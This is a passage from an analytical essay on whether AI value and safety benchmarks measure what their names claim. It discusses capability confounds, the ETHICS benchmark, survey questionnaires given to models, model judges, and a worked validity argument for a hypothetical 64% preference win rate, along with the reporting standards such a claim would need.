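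These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, but the reasoning applies to any model. People prefer competent answers, so a more capable model will win more votes even if nobody has worked on its safety. The score can still be right, because a more capable model may really give fewer dangerous doses, and users benefit whatever the cause. But the company can't cite the higher score as evidence that its safety training worked. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that ranked models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

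Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability from their results, which makes the BBQ result harder to interpret. Bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so any test that rewards general ability will tend to look more like a reasoning test than a bias test. The result shows that BBQ accuracy depends on ability, but it may still contain information about bias.

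A weak correlation between two safety benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that either is faulty. Desai and colleagues give the example of the APGAR score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and skin colour, that need not be correlated, because each reveals something different about the baby's condition. Bias may be similar. A model might recommend men and women equally often for a job but still assume in conversation that a nurse is a woman.

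If bias has several parts, we should expect low correlations, but then no single benchmark can support the claim that a model is unbiased. Similarly, a doctor who had checked only a baby's skin colour wouldn't report an APGAR score. The company would have to measure every part and explain how it combined them, or claim only that the model treats men and women equally in hiring recommendations.

### Knowing the approved answer

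*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark with more than 130,000 examples covering justice, virtue, duties, well-being and everyday moral judgment. A model might have to say whether someone who knowingly leaves a shop with too much change is honest, or whether a teacher has a duty to let students cheat. For well-being, it has to rank situations by how pleasant they are, such as learning on one's birthday or on one's wedding day that one has cancer.

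Crowdworkers wrote most of the examples. Other crowdworkers labelled them again, and the team discarded examples with low agreement. The team collected this data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and avoided divisive subjects such as capital punishment.

These choices produced clear answers but also affect what "shared" means in the paper's title. Suppose a scenario had been kept only if five workers all gave it the same label. A scenario that 98% of people judge alike would be kept 90% of the time, while one that splits people 70 to 30 would be kept only 17% of the time. The finished dataset would show high agreement even if people disagreed about most moral questions. ETHICS therefore tests judgments that nearly everyone in three countries shares, and a good score is no evidence of how a model handles disputed ones.

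Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure a model's knowledge of basic moral concepts, a more modest aim than their paper's title suggests. Desai and colleagues found that two ethics benchmarks, ETHICS and MoralChoice, share a trait with capability benchmarks. That is not a problem if the aim is to measure moral knowledge, because a test of moral knowledge ought to resemble other tests of knowledge.

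Citing an ETHICS score as evidence that a model behaves well is a problem, because a fraudster knows that fraud is wrong and could score as well as an honest person. The test also makes the moral question obvious, which real tasks rarely do. Suppose an assistant that manages a firm's accounts finds that a supplier has refunded the same invoice twice. To behave well, it has to notice the moral question, weigh honesty towards the supplier against its instructions to save money, and then act on its judgment. A correct answer about a shopper who was given too much change shows only that the assistant could classify the refund case if asked.

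Some benchmarks come closer to testing conduct. MACHIAVELLI, which Ren and colleagues describe, puts models in text-based adventure games where they must choose actions while pursuing a goal, and records how often they seek power or cause harm. But harming a character may be an accepted part of a game, so researchers would still need to check the results against what the model does in real work.

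### Human surveys given to models

Researchers also give language models questionnaires written for people. A common choice is the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Researchers then compare a model's answers with those from each country, and may conclude that the model has, for example, American values.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested whether naming a country in the prompt brings a model's answers closer to those of people there. It put 101 of the survey's questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and covered 13 combinations of language and country, from Arabic in Jordan to Spanish in Mexico. A close match with Jordanians' answers would show that a model can predict them, but not that it holds Jordanian values or would treat a Jordanian user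 as that user wants. An atheist who had read the survey results could also predict how Jordanians answer questions about religion, without sharing their beliefs.

The other claim concerns the values a model expresses when nobody tells it whom to imitate. This claim requires answers that don't depend on small changes in wording. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two Google models from 2022, PaLM and LaMDA, did not meet this condition. PaLM's answers shifted between "How important is religion in your life?" and "How unimportant is religion in your life?", and again when the question mentioned both words. LaMDA's answers diverged across similar variations of a question about family.

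Johnson's World Values Benchmark therefore asks each question in several ways, averages the results and corrects for a model's tendency to favour certain answer options. This reduces the influence of any one wording, but the average can hide how much the answers depend on wording. If a model calls religion very important under one wording and unimportant under another, the average suggests a moderate view that the model never expressed. The spread of answers across wordings should therefore appear next to the average.

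Johnson's examples come from models that are now four years old, and newer ones may be more stable. Good results on factual tests don't establish that they are. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares objective questions with questions about beliefs and finds that a model's sensitivity to the prompt depends on the task. Researchers therefore have to check stability on the value questions themselves. They should also check the answer format, since Desai and colleagues cite earlier findings that the same question can get different answers as multiple choice and as free text. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) examines whether survey questions are a credible way to evaluate models at all.

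People's survey answers also change with the wording, as the experiments on constructed preferences show. But there is more reason to think that a person's answer refers to something beyond the interview than that a model's does. Someone who says that religion is very important in their life may pray every day, which a researcher can check. A model has no family and attends no services, so it's unclear what "in your life" could mean for it. Evidence that a question works for people doesn't carry over to models, because validity is a property of how the answers are interpreted, and a model's answers have to be interpreted differently.

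A survey answer could still be a useful measure if it predicted what a model does. Researchers might ask several models, in ten different wordings, how much protecting the environment matters, and then give them tasks where the environment is relevant but not mentioned, such as planning a business trip or choosing a supplier. If models that call the environment important also suggest the train more often, their answers are some evidence of how they act, but otherwise the survey has measured only how they answer surveys.

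### Models as judges

Exact matching can score multiple-choice answers but not a paragraph of advice, so many benchmarks use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, usually alongside other scoring methods. Researchers often validate a judge by checking how closely it agrees with human annotators.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint by Gurram in which two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A grader that searched for matching text agreed with the annotators at a kappa of only 0.049, barely above chance. A single GPT-4o mini judge reached 0.567 and a panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help.

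Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no measure of rater agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share of papers without such a measure may be lower in the field as a whole.

A judge that agrees perfectly with people also repeats their mistakes. Suppose annotators read 1,000 answers, of which 100 are dangerous. They mark 60 of these as dangerous, with no false alarms, but miss the other 40, which are polite and confident. A developer then compares two judges' labels with the annotators' labels.

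| | Dangerous answers found | Agreement with annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A copies the annotators' labels | 60 of 100 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Judge B finds every dangerous answer and raises no false alarms | 100 of 100 | 96% | 0.73 |

A developer who picks the judge that agrees most often with the annotators will choose Judge A, which misses 40% of the dangerous answers. Every benchmark that uses Judge A will then reward models for dangerous answers that are politely worded. To discover that Judge B is better, the developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on the annotators, such as pharmacists' checks of each dose against a reference book.

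An automated scorer can also become the standard by which other scorers are judged. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this happened with Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a text is. A popular benchmark used it to score models' outputs, and researchers came to accept its ratings as the measure of toxicity despite its known biases. A new scorer that corrected those biases might look less accurate because its ratings would differ from Perspective API's.

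Agreement between judges has the same limits. Desai and colleagues scored four benchmarks with two judges, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B, and all their main findings held with both. This shows that the findings don't depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still be wrong about which answers are harmful, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Language models seem more dependable as judges when the question is narrow. Caban had three models classify the same 55 papers. When the task was to find which agreement statistic a paper reported, the models and Caban agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834. When they had to decide whether the statistic suited the study's design, alpha fell to 0.536. On the dimensions Caban checked, 8% to 10% of the models' supporting quotations didn't appear in the papers. It is therefore safer to ask a judge whether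 an answer recommends more than a stated dose than whether the answer is harmful, and a person should check a sample of the passages the judge cites.

### Evidence that could support a benchmark's name

The most direct test of a value benchmark is whether its scores predict how assistants behave when people use them. Suppose a harmlessness benchmark scores 40 assistants. Specialists who haven't seen the scores could read a random sample of each assistant's real conversations, with the users' permission, and count the harmful answers. If the assistants with higher scores give fewer harmful answers, the benchmark predicts harmlessness, as its name suggests.

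Researchers would then have to ask whether general ability explains the prediction. If the benchmark correlates at 0.80 with safe conduct, and general ability correlates at 0.90 with each of them, ability alone would produce a correlation of about 0.81 between the two (0.9 × 0.9). The benchmark would then add nothing to the prediction, and a mathematics test would have predicted conduct just as well. If general ability correlated at only 0.40 with each, it would account for a correlation of 0.16, and most of the benchmark's predictive power would have to come from something else.

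Testing one concept with several methods would show how much of a score depends on format. Researchers could present each of 300 dangerous and 300 harmless requests in three ways, asking a model to choose between two replies, write its own, or carry out the request with software tools in a simulated office. Specialists would score the written replies and the actions. If refusal is a real property of the models, their rankings on the dangerous requests should be similar across the three methods, and more similar to one another than to the rankings on the harmless requests.

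This design would avoid the overlap between format and concept in Desai and colleagues' comparison, but it requires a lot of resources. Some checks are easier to run. For example, Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers, so developers of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks it resembles.

An experiment could also test whether a benchmark's scores respond to bias rather than to reading comprehension. A developer could train one copy of a model on text full of stereotypes and another on text that makes it worse at reading comprehension. On a good bias benchmark, the first copy's score should get much worse and the second's should barely change. Given how BBQ accuracy works, both copies would probably lose points on it, but a score based on the direction of the errors might distinguish them.

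The specialists who read the conversations also need a definition of harm, and the benchmark's name should be no broader than that definition.

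## What a value claim must state about its evidence

Suppose a company announces that "our model is better aligned with human values, since it won 64% of 1,000 comparisons". The company randomly sampled 1,000 requests that users sent to its English-language app in one week, and had its old and new models answer each one. Twenty paid annotators in the United States each judged 50 pairs of answers, picking the one that was "more helpful to the person who asked".

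### Kane's validity argument

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Michael Kane treats the interpretation of a test score as an argument that leads from the score to a statement or an action. To validate the interpretation, one writes down each inference in the argument and looks for evidence that it holds. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, lists four inferences:

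- Scoring turns an observation into a score. The company counts each click as a win for one model and reports the share of wins.
- Generalisation treats the score as a sign of how the model would do across the whole test setting, which here means with other annotators and other requests of the same kind.
- Extrapolation goes from the test setting to real life, such as from annotators' clicks to what users value.
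- Use, which the guide calls "implications", goes from there to a decision, such as replacing the old model.

Evidence for one inference doesn't support the others, and a claim needs evidence only for the inferences it relies on. If the company said just that its annotators picked the new model's answer in 640 of these 1,000 pairs, it would need to defend only the scoring.

### Scoring

The score is sound if the clicks reflect the annotators' judgments. The company should have hidden the models' names and shown the two answers in random order, because otherwise a habit of picking the answer on the left could account for part of the lead. *Validation of educational assessments* lists further evidence for this inference, including how the testers chose and trained the raters and whether they tried out the response options.

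The response options matter because the form had no button for "no difference". Suppose annotators saw no difference in 400 of the 1,000 pairs and clicked at random, giving each model 200 wins, and the new model won 440 of the other 600. Annotators would then have preferred the new model in 44% of pairs, the old one in 16% and neither in 40%. The new model would still have received 64% of the clicks, but the company couldn't say that annotators found it more helpful 64% of the time.

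### Generalisation

The 1,000 choices came from 20 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. An annotator who likes short answers will favour the briefer model in most of their 50 pairs, so each additional choice from that person adds less information. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 61 to 67%. Because they are not, the actual margin is larger.

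The within-annotator correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if a person's choices are no more alike than choices by different people, and 1 if each person always picks the same model. A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it means that annotators' underlying rates of picking the new model typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points. One annotator might pick it half the time and another nearly 80%. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the variance of the win rate by

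1 + (choices per annotator − 1) × correlation = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

The 1,000 choices therefore contain about as much information as 170 independent ones, so the margin of error grows to about 7 points and the interval runs from about 57 to 71%. The interval would be about the same if these 20 people judged 10,000 pairs, because the main source of uncertainty is which people the company happened to hire.

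The company can estimate the correlation from its own records. The 20 individual win rates would typically differ from 64% by about 7 points if the choices were independent, and by about 16 points if the correlation were 0.1.

Requests can cause the same problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy have larger margins of error, and NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the fixed questions but not in the wider population. The company avoided much of this problem by drawing 1,000 different requests at random. If all 20 annotators had judged the same 50 requests, and choices about the same request also had a correlation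 of 0.1, the interval would be about 56 to 72%.

Even the widest of these intervals excludes 50%, so the new model's lead is unlikely to be luck. But the calculation treats the annotators as a random sample of some population. At best, that population is the people the company might have hired in the same way, so the margin of error doesn't cover differences between them and everyone else.

### Extrapolation

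*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises asking whether a claim concerns something directly measurable (a criterion) or something that isn't (a construct), and whether it concerns the property measured or a different one. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. For example, a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve textbook linear algebra problems too, but the same result is much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

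The company measured which answers its annotators picked as more helpful, then claimed that its model was aligned with human values. It assumed that helpfulness to the person asking represents human values in general, that annotators' quick judgments match what users would think later, and that 20 people in one country can represent humanity. It also assumed that a model that writes better answers will behave better when it acts, for instance by sending emails or spending money.

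Each assumption needs its own study. To examine users' later judgment, the company could randomly assign 2,000 people who ask for personal advice to the old or new model, then ask them a month later whether the advice had served them well. Suppose everyone replies, and 62% of those who used the new model say yes, compared with 55% for the old one, a difference of 7 points with a margin of error of about 4. That would support the claim that the app's users judge the new model's advice better on reflection, but it would provide no evidence about its honesty or about people who don't use the app.

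The company had also trained the new model on earlier choices by the same workforce, so the model may have learned what pleases these annotators in particular. Repeating the comparison with new annotators would show whether the lead depends on who judges the answers, and checking the facts in each answer would show whether it depends on how they are judged.

### Use

If a company already plans to release one of its two models, the win rate for helpfulness among annotators gives it some reason to choose the winner. But the win rate is hardly any evidence for selling that model to hospitals as safe. Even if specialists read 1,000 of the model's answers and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 3 in 1,000, the upper end of the 95% range. At that rate, an assistant that gives a million answers a day would give 3,000 dangerous ones.

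Every use also requires a moral premise. Suppose the new model won partly because it more often helps people read their partners' private messages. The annotators had to judge which answer was more helpful to the person asking, so they were right to pick the new model's answer without considering the partner's interests. The company needs a further premise, such as "an assistant should do what most helps its users", to conclude that it should release the model. Someone who thinks the assistant also has obligations to the partner can accept all the study's results and still reject the decision to release it.

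### The strongest sentence the data support

*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes a template for measurement tasks: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In the company's test, the amount is a 64% share of wins, and the concept is what annotators pick as more helpful to the person asking. The instances are pairs of answers, and the population is all the pairs that the two models would have produced from that week's requests. The announcement leaves the concept undefined and names no population. With the missing parts filled in, it would read:

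"Twenty paid annotators in the United States compared our old and new models' answers to 1,000 requests drawn at random from one week of our English-language app. They had to pick the answer more helpful to the user, and they picked the new model's 64% of the time (95% interval 57 to 71%, allowing for differences between annotators)."

This claim is much smaller, but it is true and could help someone choose between the two models. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about the Olympiad problems, which can support narrower claims even though they don't measure reasoning in general. If the company ran the month-long study, it could add a sentence about users' later judgment. To add "human values", it would need evidence from many countries about many values, and a defence of how it weighed those values against one another.

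### Eight limits

The rewritten sentence still leaves out information readers need. The table lists what the company should state and the mistake each statement prevents.

| What to state | In the company's case | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 20 paid annotators in the United States | People everywhere prefer the new model |
| What the question was, and how the company defined the concept | "More helpful to the person who asked" | The new model is also more honest, or fairer to other people |
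| Whether the answers were stable | Unknown, because nobody judged a pair twice | All 640 picks express settled preferences |
| What the scale permits one to say | How often each model won, but not by how much | The new model is 64% better, or its gains outweigh its losses |
| How the company pooled disagreement | One person judged each pair, and every choice counted equally | Every annotator leaned towards the new model |
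| Which situations the company sampled | One week of requests in English, with written answers only | The new model also behaves better in other languages or when it uses tools |
| Whether the company trained the system on the measure | Yes, on earlier choices by the same workforce | The win rate is independent evidence of improvement |
| Which moral premise leads from "people favour this" to "we should do this" | An assistant should do what most helps its users | The data alone show that the company should release the model |

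Some of these limits only narrow the claim, but others could reverse it for certain people. For instance, the average would be 64% if 15 annotators picked the new model 72% of the time and the other five picked it 40% of the time. If those five use screen readers and find the new model's layout hard to follow, the new model may be worse for blind users. The company could discover this by publishing each annotator's win rate beside the average and asking those who differ most for their reasons.

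The limit on training matters most when a company uses the same measure to train a model and to decide whether to release it, as OpenAI did with user ratings of the GPT-4o update.

### What existing standards require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main professional rules for tests in the United States. Three associations of psychologists and educational researchers publish them jointly, and they have been free to read since 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The current edition dates from 2014, and AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) introduces the committee that is revising it.

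AI researchers have made their own proposals. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks and then offered a checklist of 27 items under eight headings. Salaudeen and colleagues start with the claim and then identify the evidence it needs.

Official guidance is newer. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and invited comments on it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued advice for independent evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

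| Document | What it would ask of the company | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) | State each intended interpretation and use of the score, with evidence for each | How to apply rules for testing people when the people are the judges and a model takes the test |
| Checklist by Bean and colleagues | Define "aligned", justify the sample size, report uncertainty, describe the annotators and show how far their ratings vary | Whether annotators would repeat their answers, and which moral premise the decision needs |
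| Framework by Salaudeen and colleagues | Say whether the claim is about clicks or a construct, and give more evidence the wider the gap | How much evidence is enough |
| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Set an objective, choose a suitable test and qualify the claims made from it | Judgments by people, since the draft covers automated benchmarks |
| Guidance by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Define the construct, justify the choice of test and check automated scores against human judgments | How to interpret results, and how to test what a model tends to do |

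These documents agree that evaluators should define what they measure and explain why the test measures it. Several of the network's recommendations match Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources.

The official guidance also has a large gap on value claims. A claim that a model respects people's values is mainly about how the model tends to behave, not what it can do. The network calls tests of such tendencies "propensity evaluations" and excludes them from its guidance. NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities, although Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft acknowledges other uses. The company could follow all of this guidance in its automated tests and still publish its announcement about human values.

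European rules are somewhat stricter. According to the network, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that the results of model evaluations are valid inside and outside the test setting and that others can reproduce them. But that chapter is about assessing serious risks, not a company's advertising.

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists as open questions how evaluators can establish construct validity, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and how to involve the public in assessments.

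### The cost of better evidence

A developer who tests a new version every week can't run a month-long study each time. But some improvements require few extra judgments. If 200 annotators judged five pairs each, instead of 20 judging 50, there would still be 1,000 judgments, but the interval would shrink to about 60 to 68%. The company would spend more on recruitment and training, and would learn less about each annotator.

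Repeating a few pairs to check stability also takes little work. Suppose each of the 20 annotators judged five of their pairs again a week later, and 15 of the 100 choices changed. If we treat the repeats as independent, the true rate of change for the whole group would probably lie between 8% and 22%.

Finding realistic test cases is harder because it takes experts' time. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the time needed, working with an organisation of social workers who use chatbots in American schools. The social workers helped fill in a template that describes who uses the system, what the test should measure and what every test case must contain. A language model then wrote test cases from the template and some real examples. In a small study, six experts from the organisation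 found these more realistic than cases written from examples and a two-sentence description. This is encouraging, but a realistic case may still be rare, so invented cases can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. For that, the company needs a random sample of real requests.

Developers can also save money by matching the evidence to the stakes. A few hundred comparisons may be enough to choose between two ways of formatting emails, because a mistake would do little harm and the company could reverse it. A company that can't afford the evidence for a broad claim can make a narrower one at no extra cost.

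### Checklists filled in without thought

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, argue that developers have seldom adopted forms and checklists, which make evaluators repeat work they have already done for other documents. They built a system that assembles records automatically from published sources and accepts incomplete ones. When they applied it to 635 benchmarks, the median record was only 10.7% complete. Automation saves work, but it can't recover a moral premise that nobody has published.

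A completed form can also mislead readers. In an article on NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), Corporate Compliance Insights warns that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". The framework is a draft method in which organisations design each assessment around their own objectives instead of a fixed list. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that no single checklist can settle whether a claim is valid. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, but they recommend publishing the answers with an explanation for each item skipped.

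Explanations can become routine, so it helps to ask for facts that somebody else can check. If you ask a company whether it considered how stable its annotators' answers were, it can say yes without thinking, but if you ask what share of repeated judgments changed, it has to give a number or admit that nobody looked. The company should also publish the annotators' instructions, because a summary may describe a narrow question as a broad one.

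Honest reporting can put a company at a commercial disadvantage, since a company that lists eight limits may look worse than a competitor that lists none. Outsiders can seldom correct this impression. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party. Customers could reduce the disadvantage by asking every supplier for the same information. For example, a hospital choosing between two assistants could disregard any win rate unless the supplier also provided the annotators' instructions, the individual results and a statement of how it had used the measure in training.
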